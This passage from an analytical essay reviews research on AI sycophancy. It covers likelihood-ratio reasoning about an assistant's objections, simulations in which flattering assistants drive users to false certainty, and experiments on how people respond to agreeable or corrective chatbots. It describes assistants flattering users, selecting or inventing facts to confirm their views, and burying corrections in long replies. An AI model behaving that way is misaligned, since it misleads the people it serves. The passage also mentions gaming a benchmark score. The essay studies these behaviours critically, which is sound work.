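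The Pander Score can't provide these figures because its propositions have no answer key, and many couldn't have one. Calculating them would require claims with settled answers, including plenty that the user gets right. Many experiments on sycophancy, including Feng and colleagues', leave out cases where the user is right.

A test needs many right claims because the likelihood ratio divides by f, the rate at which the assistant objects to them, and f is usually small. Suppose an assistant objects to 36% of wrong claims and, in a test, to 4 of 100 right ones. The estimated ratio is 9, but the 95% interval for f runs from about 1% to 10%, and that uncertainty alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to over 30. With 40 objections to 1,000 right claims, the range narrows to about 7 to 12. Estimating the ratio separately for each topic would require a sample of that size per topic,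 and new samples for each new version of the assistant.

Business plans are even harder to assess. Someone can check whether a price covers a cost, but nobody knows whether an abandoned plan would have succeeded.

### Developers and users adapt

A game theorist can accept that a deployed model follows a fixed rule and still argue that the players to study are developers and users. Developers release new versions and keep the ones that do well with users, while users learn which replies to trust. The two groups can adapt to each other over many versions, even if each version stays fixed.

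In a market where 30% of plans are sound, the assistant that approves every sound plan and 3/7 of flawed ones approves 60% of all plans, and half of those are sound. Users learn this from experience and launch when it approves. The developer notices that approval pleases people and releases a version that approves 60% of flawed plans. This version approves 72% of all plans, but only 42% of those are sound. Users who still rely on their experience with the old version launch more plans, and more of them fail. When users notice, they stop acting on approval, and the developer has a reason to make the next version stricter.

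Anyone could have measured each version correctly, but the old measurement would have misled users about the new one. The theory adds a prediction that approval will tend to become less informative if the developer profits from it and users can't see the rule.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce this kind of strategic behaviour. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, who trained reinforcement-learning agents in Crawford–Sobel games and found that the agents' messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew. Those agents learned from the consequences of their messages, whereas the eight language models were first given the game in a prompt. Preference training is somewhere in between, because it rewards replies for how people react to them, but those people are usually rating a reply and seldom live with the consequences of a decision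 such as a launch.

The reply does not show that an assistant's current behaviour must match an equilibrium. Adaptation takes time, users may learn slowly or not at all, and developers have goals besides approval. When a user is judging an objection they have just read, the current version's measured rates are a better guide than the theory. The theory is more useful for judging how long those rates will last.

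Measurement can itself encourage strategic behavior, because developers have a reason to train for a score once it affects sales. A developer could lower its assistant's Pander Score by making the assistant vaguer or more stubborn, without making its objections any more accurate. The benchmark's researchers say that it isn't meant as a training target. They keep an unpublished set of propositions and plan to replace the public ones regularly. New propositions would expose a model that had learned the old ones, but not one that had become equally stubborn about everything.

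## Whether a user who expects flattery can correct for it

Flattery harms a user when she gives it more weight than it deserves, so the harm depends on whether she can work out how much to discount it.

### Examples chosen to fit a hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths analyse a user who reasons perfectly but does not suspect the assistant of flattery. She states a hypothesis, and the assistant replies with examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true.

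Suppose the user is 60% sure that offices want cooked lunches, and asks how similar businesses have done. If offices want the lunches, three in four such businesses succeed, and if they don't, one in four does. If the assistant picked businesses at random, it would be correct for her to triple her odds after a success story and cut them to a third after a failure.

Instead, the assistant makes up its example to suit whichever hypothesis she states. The proof assumes that she states each hypothesis as often as she believes it, so 60% of the time she says that offices want the lunches and 40% of the time that they don't. The chance of a success story is then

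0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

A success story raises her estimate to 82%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. On average, she ends up at

0.55 × 82% + 0.45 × 33% = 60%

This is exactly where she started, and the calculation didn't depend on what offices really want. The general proof works the same way. Each kind of example turns up as often as her own beliefs predict, so under Bayes' rule the rises and falls in her confidence cancel out. If offices didn't want the lunches and the assistant had picked real businesses at random, a single example would have lowered her estimate to 45% on average, and more examples would have lowered it further.

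Individual users' beliefs move away from 60%, though. If she keeps repeating that offices want the lunches, about six of the next eight examples will be success stories, enough to make her 99% sure. In a long conversation she becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis or the other. Since the average belief must stay at 60%, 60% of users like her become convinced that offices want the lunches and the other 40% that they don't, regardless of which is true.

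Her only mistake is to treat the examples as independent evidence. If she knew that the assistant made them up to match her statement, she would give them a likelihood ratio of 1 and stay at 60%. The proof therefore does not show whether a suspicious user would be misled.

### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people, using a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. They then saw two more sequences from GPT-5.1. After each of the three sequences, they gave their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

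Each of the five groups had an assistant with different instructions. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a confirming assistant might offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess, while a disconfirming one might offer 2-8-14, which doesn't. A third assistant used a fixed list of random even numbers. The default assistant had no instructions about which sequences to choose. The fifth had instructions to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% of its group found the rule. The table shows the results for the other four.

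| Sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default assistant | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default assistant. About 70% of the random-sequence group still had the wrong rule at the end, so much of their loss of confidence was justified. The default group became slightly more confident, although 94% were wrong.

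The five groups differed significantly overall, but several of the planned comparisons between pairs of groups were inconclusive:

- The confirming group found the rule less often than the disconfirming group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.143).
- The confirming and default groups did not differ significantly in discovery (p = 0.686) or confidence (p = 0.159). Batista and Griffiths had predicted that the confirming group would do about the same or worse, so this doesn't count against them. They also report that the two groups were statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a gap in discovery of up to 11.9 points, which is twice the default group's entire rate.
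- The default group found the rule significantly less often than the disconfirming group (p = 0.043), but only on a one-sided test.

The comparison between the random and default groups was not planned, but the large gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from 13 to 34 points. Uneven dropout probably doesn't explain it either. In the random group, 16% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. Even if all of that 16% had failed to find the rule, the random group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

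The disconfirming assistant was about half as successful as the random one. Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison either, but it suggests that contradicting every guess helps less than providing evidence that doesn't depend on the guess.

The confirming assistant's sequences all obeyed the true rule, so it misled people through selection alone. Nobody warned the participants that an assistant might choose sequences to suit them, so we can't infer from the experiment whether a warning would have helped.

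### Simulating a suspicious user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, compared a user who expects flattery with one who doesn't. Their simulated user wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as she currently believes it.
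2. The assistant privately sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer.
3. At the sycophancy rate λ (which they call π), the assistant gives the reply that best supports her stated opinion. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of λ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99% confidence in the wrong answer at any point. Any spiral comes from the feedback between the user's opinions and the assistant's replies, because the assistant isn't programmed to convince her of anything.

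A *naive* user thinks every reply is a fact picked at random. An *informed* user knows exactly how the assistant chooses its replies, but not how often it flatters (λ). She starts by treating every λ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then estimates λ and the answer to her question together. Each kind of user talked to an assistant that could invent facts and to one that could only select from true ones.

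| | Assistant may invent facts | Assistant selects true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals exceed the λ = 0 baseline from λ = 0.1 and reach 50% at λ = 1 | Spirals are rarer, but still exceed the baseline from λ = 0.1 |
| Informed user | Spirals are much rarer, exceed the baseline from λ = 0.1 to 0.5, and decline from about 0.6 | Spirals exceed the baseline from λ = 0.2 and are more common than with invented facts |

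The baseline is above zero because even an impartial assistant can report an unlucky run of facts. A naive user reaches 99% confidence in the wrong answer once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. With an impartial assistant, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, Chandra and colleagues also simulated an assistant that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. At every λ above zero, it misled naive users less often than the flattering assistant. Flattering inventions mislead more often because they push the user further towards what she already thinks, which makes her more likely to say it again.

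True facts selected to flatter can trap a naive user in the same way. If she states the wrong answer, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two facts supports it. If the assistant always flatters, its next reply is more likely to support the wrong answer than to contradict it once she is more than about 71% sure of that answer.

### Why moderate flattery is harder to correct for

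For an informed user, an assistant that invents facts behaves like the random flatterer from earlier, with a signal that is right 60% of the time. If she knew that λ was 0.3, she would give its agreement a likelihood ratio of 1.24, and 22 agreements in a row would raise her confidence from 50% to 99%. At λ = 0.9 the ratio is only 1.02, so she would need 219 in a row, which is more than the conversation allows. Extreme flattery is therefore nearly harmless once she recognises it, but a moderate flatterer's agreement still deserves some weight and can sometimes mislead her.

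Moderate flattery is also harder to recognise. Suppose she always states the same opinion and the assistant agrees 70% of the time. That rate would result if her opinion were wrong and λ were 0.5, or if her opinion were right and λ were 0.25. She could not distinguish the two cases by collecting more replies to the same opinion.

She can find out by stating the opposite opinion, which the assistant would agree with 80% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. Chandra and colleagues' user does this without meaning to, because when she is 50% confident in each answer, she states both equally often. She soon notices that an extreme flatterer agrees with both. As she becomes more confident in one answer, however, she states the other less often, and it gets harder for her to notice that the assistant would have agreed with that too.

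Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths mislead informed users more than inventions do because they leave weaker statistical evidence of flattery. An assistant that always flatters and can invent facts agrees with every opinion. One that always flatters but must use true facts agrees with 84% of right opinions and 64% of wrong ones, because sometimes both facts available to it contradict the user. An impartial assistant agrees with 60% and 40%. For the lunch plan, an assistant might truthfully mention a caterer that charges $13 and leave out two that closed. The user could check everything it told her and find no errors.

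A second, less worrying reason may be that selected truths are still informative if the user reads them correctly. When the assistant always flatters but uses only true facts, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 (84% over 64%). Its disagreement has a ratio of 2.25 (36% over 16%), higher than the 1.5 for an impartial assistant's, because it disagrees only when both facts are against her. An informed user should therefore keep listening to it, and she will occasionally be misled by chance. She can't learn anything from an assistant that invents support for every opinion, so it can't make her confident in either answer. A low rate of spirals therefore doesn't prove that an assistant is useful.

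### A limit on how often an informed user can be misled

Chandra and colleagues conclude that even an informed, ideally rational user "remains vulnerable". We can calculate how vulnerable without running a simulation.

Imagine many conversations, half about true claims and half about false ones, with assistants whose sycophancy rates are distributed as the user's prior says. Now take only the conversations in which she reaches 99% confidence in the claim, and stop each one at the moment she first does. If her model and her prior are correct, the claim is true in at least 99% of these conversations. So

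P(reaches 99% and claim false) ≤ 1/99 × P(reaches 99% and claim true)

Only half of the claims are true, so the probability on the right is at most 1/2. Since the other half are false, dividing both sides by 1/2 gives

P(reaches 99%, given that the claim is false) ≤ 1/99

If she starts at even odds, she therefore has at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over her prior on λ. This holds for conversations of any length and for both inventing and selecting assistants. It holds even though the assistant's replies depend on what she says, because she accounts for that when she updates.

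For other starting points and confidence thresholds, the limit is her starting odds on the false claim multiplied by (1 − t)/t, where t is the threshold:

| Starting confidence in the false claim | Chance of reaching 75% | Chance of reaching 90% | Chance of reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | at most 8% | at most 3% | at most 0.3% |
| 50% | at most 33% | at most 11% | at most 1% |
| 80% | already there | at most 44% | at most 4% |

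The limit is much looser for a user who will act on 75% confidence, or who was already fairly sure of the false claim. This is also true without flattery. In about 30% of the simulated conversations with an assistant the user knew to be impartial, her confidence in the wrong answer still rose from 50% to 75% at some point.

The informed users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations meet the conditions for the limit. They know how the assistant works, and their prior gives every value of λ equal weight, as does a simple average of the simulated rates. Their average rate of spirals therefore can't exceed about 1%, whereas naive users reach 50% at λ = 1.

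Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found rates well within the limit. With an inventing assistant, 44.5% of naive users ended up at least 99% sure of the wrong answer at λ = 0.8, and 50.6% at λ = 1. For informed users, the rate was below 0.2% at every λ tested. Konigsberg ran 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting for informed users, so 0.2% is at most two or three conversations. These samples are too small to confirm or rule out the small increases that Chandra and colleagues found.

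The limit applies to the average over λ, so the rate could be higher at some values. The informed user's prior gives 40% probability to values from 0.1 to 0.5, where inventing assistants raised the rate of spirals above the baseline. Her average rate within that range could be as high as 1/(99 × 0.4), or 2.5%. If she knew λ exactly, the limit would be 1/99 at every value, which is a good reason to measure λ and publish it. The limit doesn't apply to a naive user, because she gives no weight to any λ above zero.

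### What this leaves of the claim

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports that half of simulated users became deluded when the assistant always flattered them. These users were naive, and were ideal only in that they applied Bayes' rule perfectly, since their model of the assistant was false.

The claim about informed users is true but much weaker. Sycophancy raises their rate of spirals above the baseline. But anyone who is 99% sure should expect to be wrong one time in a hundred, and on average these users are wrong no more often than that. The simulation treats the two answers symmetrically, so, averaged over the prior, at least 99 informed users reach 99% confidence in the right answer for every one who reaches it in the wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Kamenica and Gentzkow's example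 of a prosecutor persuading a judge, but that judge convicts at 50% confidence, which leaves far more room for error.

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increases can be small, and respond that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point about scale, but it doesn't show that a warning would leave most of those users exposed if they could use it as well as the simulated user does.

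Real users probably can't correct for flattery. The simulated user knows the exact procedure that produces each reply, while a real one would struggle even to find a reliable value for λ. Chandra and colleagues put it at roughly 50% to 70%, based on the SycEval benchmark. Batista and Griffiths report from the same benchmark that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. A user would discount the assistant's agreement much more heavily using the first figure than the second.

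Chandra and colleagues also mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected his chatbot of flattery, but his delusions continued. His case suggests that people may not discount flattery as an ideal reasoner would, even when they notice it, but it is not evidence that an ideal reasoner would fail to correct for it.

The published follow-ups raise different issues. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) object that Chandra and colleagues rely on heuristic arguments and case studies to explain how users move from one belief to another. Ghosh and colleagues propose a model in which a user's opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional, and flattery above a critical threshold strengthens her initial view.

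Konigsberg accepts that informed users can protect themselves but argues that they still mislead other people. In his simulation, each user then talked to a listener who assumed she was an ordinary honest source. Compared with an impartial assistant, one that flattered in every reply lowered the listener's average belief in the right answer by 9.8 points if the user was informed and 11.4 points if she was naive.

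This result is weaker than it sounds. An informed user learns nothing from an assistant that always flatters and invents its facts, so she stays near 50% and gives her listener about as many facts for one side as for the other. The listener also stays near 50% on average. The 9.8 points are mostly knowledge the listener missed, and a user who had consulted nobody would have "infected" him about as much. When informed users talked to an assistant that selected true facts, Konigsberg found no reliable effect on their listeners, although Chandra and colleagues had found that this combination produced more spirals than invented facts did. We would expect this if informed users still learn from selected truths.

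### Discounting only the praise

A user without a detailed model of her assistant might trust everything it says a bit less. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows how a rational person would do this by giving some weight to the official account of how a source produces its messages and the rest to an alternative account. She then discounts rare messages more than common ones, because a message that is surprising under the official account makes the alternative more plausible. Noor and Yang's example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which may make the recipient suspect a scam.

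Their theory, which isn't about chatbots, suggests that general distrust is a poor defence against flattery. The earlier assistant flatters in 60% of its replies and otherwise reports a signal that is right 90% of the time, so its objections have a likelihood ratio of 9 and its approval has a ratio of 1.5. If the user gives 80% weight to this account and 20% to the possibility that the assistant's verdicts are coin tosses, the ratio for approval falls only to 1.4, but the ratio for an objection falls to 2.9.

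If the first account was correct, she has lost most of the value of the assistant's objections by discounting them along with its praise, which was already weak evidence. She would do better to discount only the praise, unless she has reason to think the assistant also objects out of habit.

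## How people respond when an assistant disagrees

An objection with a likelihood ratio of 9 doesn't help a user who doesn't notice it. Researchers who study how people respond to assistants separately measure what people go on to believe or choose, how much they like the assistant, and whether they notice that it disagreed. The user with the lunch plan might raise her price but resent the assistant for it, or she might enjoy the conversation, miss the sentence about her losses and launch at $9.50.

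Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, distinguish between users who switch sides after reading an AI's reply and users who keep their position but become more or less confident in it. If an objection lowers the user's confidence in her price from 90% to 60%, she has responded strongly, but a study that measured only whether she still thought the price was right would record no change.

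### Choices after a chat with a flattering assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. The decisions included sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill, investing in a fund and naming a price for two bags of coffee. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a lot or a little. They then, at random, either decided straight away, chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2), or chatted with the same models given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

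The main measure was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other. An assistant that pushes people further towards what they already favour would widen this gap.

The ordinary assistant did favor whatever people were leaning toward. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might come up across the 30 tasks and had another model check which of them appeared in each conversation. The second and third rows below come from their regression results, and the gap is measured in standard deviations of people's choices.

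| | No chat | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of considerations that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Chance of mentioning a given supporting consideration | – | 40% | 45% |
| Chance of mentioning a given opposing consideration | – | 26% | 15% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

(Conlon and Schwardmann say the ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user. That figure adds together the differences for the two leanings, which average about 14 points each.)

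Despite the flattery, talking to the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly only in the coffee task. At the loose threshold used for single tasks, chance alone would produce one or two results like that. With the more sycophantic assistant, the gap was about the same as without a chat, so flattery did move people towards their leanings, but not enough to outweigh whatever was moving them towards the middle.

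Few researchers expected this result. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap. Only six predicted both that it would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would work in the opposite direction.

### Why the conversations were not babbling

After a chat, the gap fell below 1.03 and people's answers improved. On tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax bill, errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the ordinary assistant. If the assistant's words had carried no information, the gap would have stayed the same for users who ignored them and should have grown for users who believed the flattery. Neither group's answers would have become more accurate.

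A conversation can be informative even if the assistant's verdict isn't. Suppose the assistant tells the user that her lunch plan is promising and mentions five points in its favor and three against it, roughly the usual proportion for an ordinary assistant. She has probably thought of most of the five points in its favor, since they are why she likes the plan. The three against it are more likely to be new to her, and if one of them is the cost of couriers, she can check it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this explanation among others, including that people discount the friendly tone, much as employers discount good grades when every student gets A's.

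The data fit the idea that content mattered more than tone. The share of supporting considerations was a better predictor of a chat's effect on people's choices than the assistant's level of agreement, and flattery was the weakest predictor. The cheap-talk view may therefore apply to statements like "your plan is promising" but not to the rest of the reply.

Having three more minutes to think might also explain the effect. Conlon and Schwardmann reject this explanation because the content of the conversations made a difference. That argument isn't decisive, since extra time could have narrowed the gap in both chat groups and the stronger flattery could have widened it again in one. Their better evidence is that the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer. A group that spent three minutes thinking alone would test the explanation directly.

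People also felt surer of their decisions after a chat, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. But the more sycophantic assistant raised certainty more and reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. A user therefore can't use her confidence after a chat to judge how much the assistant taught her.

General wariness didn't seem to matter either. Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the ordinary assistant much like everyone else. People who used AI at least weekly moved towards the middle more than less frequent users did, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on inexperience.

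This result is compatible with the number-rule experiment because an assistant can be better than no advice and still much worse than an impartial sample. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the assistant with no advice. In the number-rule experiment, people who used a default assistant did far worse than people who saw random sequences, which gave them independent evidence.

### Advice about personal conflicts

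Few people mind much if they are wrong about the price of two bags of coffee. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied quarrels, where a user has more reason to want agreement.

In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment with people, 804 participants read a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is to blame. The forum had blamed the person telling the story, but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined themselves as that person and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an assistant set up to be either sycophantic or not.

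The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The averages are approximate because they are calculated from the differences and percentages that Cheng and colleagues report.

| | Non-sycophantic assistant | Sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict: "I was in the right" | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Imagined conflict: willing to repair it | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Own conflict: "I was in the right" | 4.2 | 5.2 |
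| Own conflict: willing to repair it | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The journal *Science* has since published the paper (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*). WUOT's radio report (2026) describes people in the live-chat experiment as 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. These percentages compare average ratings, so the 25% is a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. On balance, even people who talked to the sycophantic assistant were still willing to make amends.

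The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, about half as large for feeling in the right and about a third as large for willingness to repair the conflict. Someone who lived through a quarrel knows more about it than she could learn from a paragraph, so one more opinion should move her less. It is also harder to say whether the live conversations misled anyone, because nobody knows who was to blame in those 800 private disputes. In the first experiment, the forum's verdict gave a rough answer.

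Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. This analysis was exploratory, but its result resembles that of Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where the more sycophantic assistant left out opposing considerations and people stayed closer to their original leanings.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

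Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team compared. Cheng and colleagues report that their "sycophantic" assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the unusual assistant in their experiment was the non-sycophantic one, which was less agreeable than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann tested what happens when the assistant is more agreeable than usual or absent. Their "more sycophantic" assistant favoured users' leanings more than any of the 54 other models they tested.

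Conlon and Schwardmann found that the gap between the two groups was 0.81 with the less sycophantic assistant, 1.00 with the more sycophantic one, and 1.03 among people who decided without a chat. Even the more sycophantic assistant was therefore no worse than no assistant. Without the no-chat group, they would have seen only the increase of about 23% from 0.81 to 1.00, and could have reported that sycophantic AI polarises choices. Cheng and colleagues had no such group, so the one-point difference in their live experiment could mean that flattery made people more self-righteous, that candour made them less so, or some of each.

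In an experiment by Atamer and colleagues (2026), 482 adults considered interpersonal dilemmas. Agreement from an AI raised their confidence in their judgement, while disagreement did not significantly lower it. If Cheng and colleagues' participants reacted the same way, most of the difference came from the flattery. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment could have missed a small fall in confidence.

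How people respond probably also depends on the subject. An estimate of a tax bill can be wrong by a definite amount, and a user has little reason to defend it. If the assistant objects to what she did in a quarrel, it is also criticising her, and she can attribute the objection to a difference in values. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that moral tasks differed from the rest, but sharing $3 with a stranger is a mild test of someone's self-image. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake. They also cite Rathje and colleagues, who found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarised political issues, although models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge sometimes did.

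The realistic alternative to an assistant is also sometimes another person's advice. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested said the writer was not at fault in an average of 51% of the posts where the Reddit forum had blamed the writer. A chat that replaces three minutes of thinking alone may well help, but a user whose friend would have told her to apologise could end up worse off by asking the assistant instead, even if it is better than no adviser.

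### Whether people like an assistant that disagrees

In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again, even though it made them less willing to repair a conflict. The simplest explanation is that people judge an adviser partly by whether it agrees with them, as a reasonable person would if she were fairly sure she was right.

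In *Does AI Encourage Lax Thinking...*, Hall and Hart (2026) compared three chatbots. Lee (2026) reports in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), that 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem that mattered to them. One chatbot validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

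People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they understood their relationship better or made a wiser decision.

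Conlon and Schwardmann's participants responded very slightly less favourably to the more sycophantic assistant than to the ordinary one. On a five-point scale, they rated the sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant.

The three experiments are consistent if people like about as much agreement as current assistants already provide. People liked the assistant less when Cheng and colleagues and Hall and Hart made it agree less, but they did not like it more when Conlon and Schwardmann made it agree more. This is an inference across different topics and measures of liking. Each experiment also asked people soon after they talked to the assistant, and someone whose lunch business later failed might come to like the agreeable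 assistant less.

People can also like an assistant without being persuaded by it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in an AI but left their attitudes to self-driving cars largely unchanged. A satisfaction score therefore doesn't show whether an assistant's arguments, including its objections, persuaded anyone.

### Objections that readers miss

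So far we have assumed that users know when the assistant disagrees with them. Conlon and Schwardmann made disagreement easy to notice by telling the assistant to keep each reply to about two sentences. Ordinary replies are often much longer, and *Pushback in a Haystack* tests what happens to corrections inside them.

The paper tested seven models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba on false statements taken from exam questions, such as a claim that sunspots increase every hundred years. In the main test, a student asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers, but neither asked whether it was true. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, counting indirect remarks such as calling the statement an oversimplification.

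In 29.4% of all replies, the model both pushed back on the statement and affirmed it, so nearly half of the replies that pushed back also contained some approval. Gemini 2.5 Pro did both in 60.1% of its replies. The approval usually came first. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the replies that pushed back did so only indirectly. Models were less likely to push back when the user attributed the false statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

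The researchers then showed replies to 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person read one kind of reply to five false statements: an explicit correction, an indirect one, an affirmation followed by an indirect correction, or an affirmation alone. Participants rated each statement's accuracy from 1 to 5 before and after reading the reply. To disguise the purpose, the researchers presented the task as a test of the model's study suggestions and asked for three search terms from each reply.

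Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably lowered people's ratings of how accurate a false statement was. The table shows how often people rated the statement as somewhat or very inaccurate after reading the reply.

| Correction in the reply | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit | 46.7% | 43.8% |

In more than half the ratings, people did not identify the statement as inaccurate, even after an explicit correction. This is partly because models' answers to requests of this kind averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback.

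Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only the affirmation followed by an indirect correction significantly changed ratings in the right direction. They may have read indirect criticism differently, but they were also more highly educated. Chance is another possible explanation, because each combination of language and reply had only about 25 participants if the researchers divided people evenly.

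Missed objections do the same damage as random flattery. Suppose an assistant always reports its signal about whether the user is right, the signal is correct 90% of the time, and the user notices half of the assistant's objections. An objection she notices has a likelihood ratio of 9. But she sees no objection in 55% of the cases where she is wrong and 95% of the cases where she is right, so seeing no objection has a ratio of only 1.7, instead of the 9 it would have if she noticed every objection. She would get the same ratios from an assistant whose objections she always noticed but which flattered her, at random, in half the cases where it would otherwise object.

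The researchers also tested a remedy in which the model had to begin its answer with "Wait a minute". They got the idea partly from the Qwen models, which pushed back often and used the word "wait" in over 95% of their written reasoning, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 500 requests per model and language, the phrase could make models push back more often, whether it was in English or in the user's language. In English, some models then corrected false statements about as often as when a user asked directly whether the statements were true. The phrase also reduced affirmation and hedging but did not always remove them.

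The phrase also led some models to object to true statements. Suppose a model had objected to 65% of false statements and 5% of true ones, and the phrase raised those rates to 85% and 15%. An objection's likelihood ratio would fall from 13 to 5.7, while the ratio for a reply without an objection would rise from 2.7 to 5.7. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether false alarms or missed errors do the user more harm. The researchers tested the remedy only on models, so we don't know whether readers would notice the extra corrections.

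Recognising an assistant's flattery is a separate skill from noticing its objections. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users recognised flattery by stock praise such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Others compared the reply with another model's, reworded a question and checked for contradictions, or pretended to be someone else.

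One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup submitted ideas with weak business logic and found that it supported them anyway. The user was informally measuring how often the assistant approves flawed plans, which is much better evidence of how reliable its approval is than words like "Beautiful" are. A user who watches only for compliments may also overlook a one-sided selection of facts, which predicted people's choices better than flattery did in Conlon and Schwardmann's data. People who write about sycophancy on Reddit have already noticed it, so we can't tell from their posts how many other users do.

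### Why a user might not change her mind

Suppose the assistant says that the lunch plan loses money and the user launches it anyway. We can't tell from her decision alone whether she missed the objection, noticed it and correctly gave it little weight, or dismissed good evidence.

A user who correctly discounts an assistant's objection can end up changing her confidence very little. For example, an objection from the habitual objector described earlier should lower her confidence in her price only from 90% to 84%. A seven-point rating scale might not detect that change.

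IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments in which people tended to reject an AI's contradictory suggestions when events matched their expectations, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning. Suspecting a malfunction is reasonable if the system often raises false alarms, but if it rarely does, users who assume one dismiss replies that could have helped them.

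Someone who rejects an objection may still have learned from it. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports on a 440-person experiment in which conflicting advice, presented as coming from an AI, was linked to lower confidence. The drop was larger among people who rejected the advice. Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern, so it isn't necessarily irrational.

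Suppose two people are each choosing between two answers, and the AI's disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The first is 70% sure of her answer. The disagreement lowers this to 61%, so she keeps her answer but is less confident in it. The second is 55% sure. The disagreement lowers this to 45%, so he switches and is now 55% sure of the other answer. Both gave the disagreement the same weight, even though only he changed his answer and only she ended up less confident.

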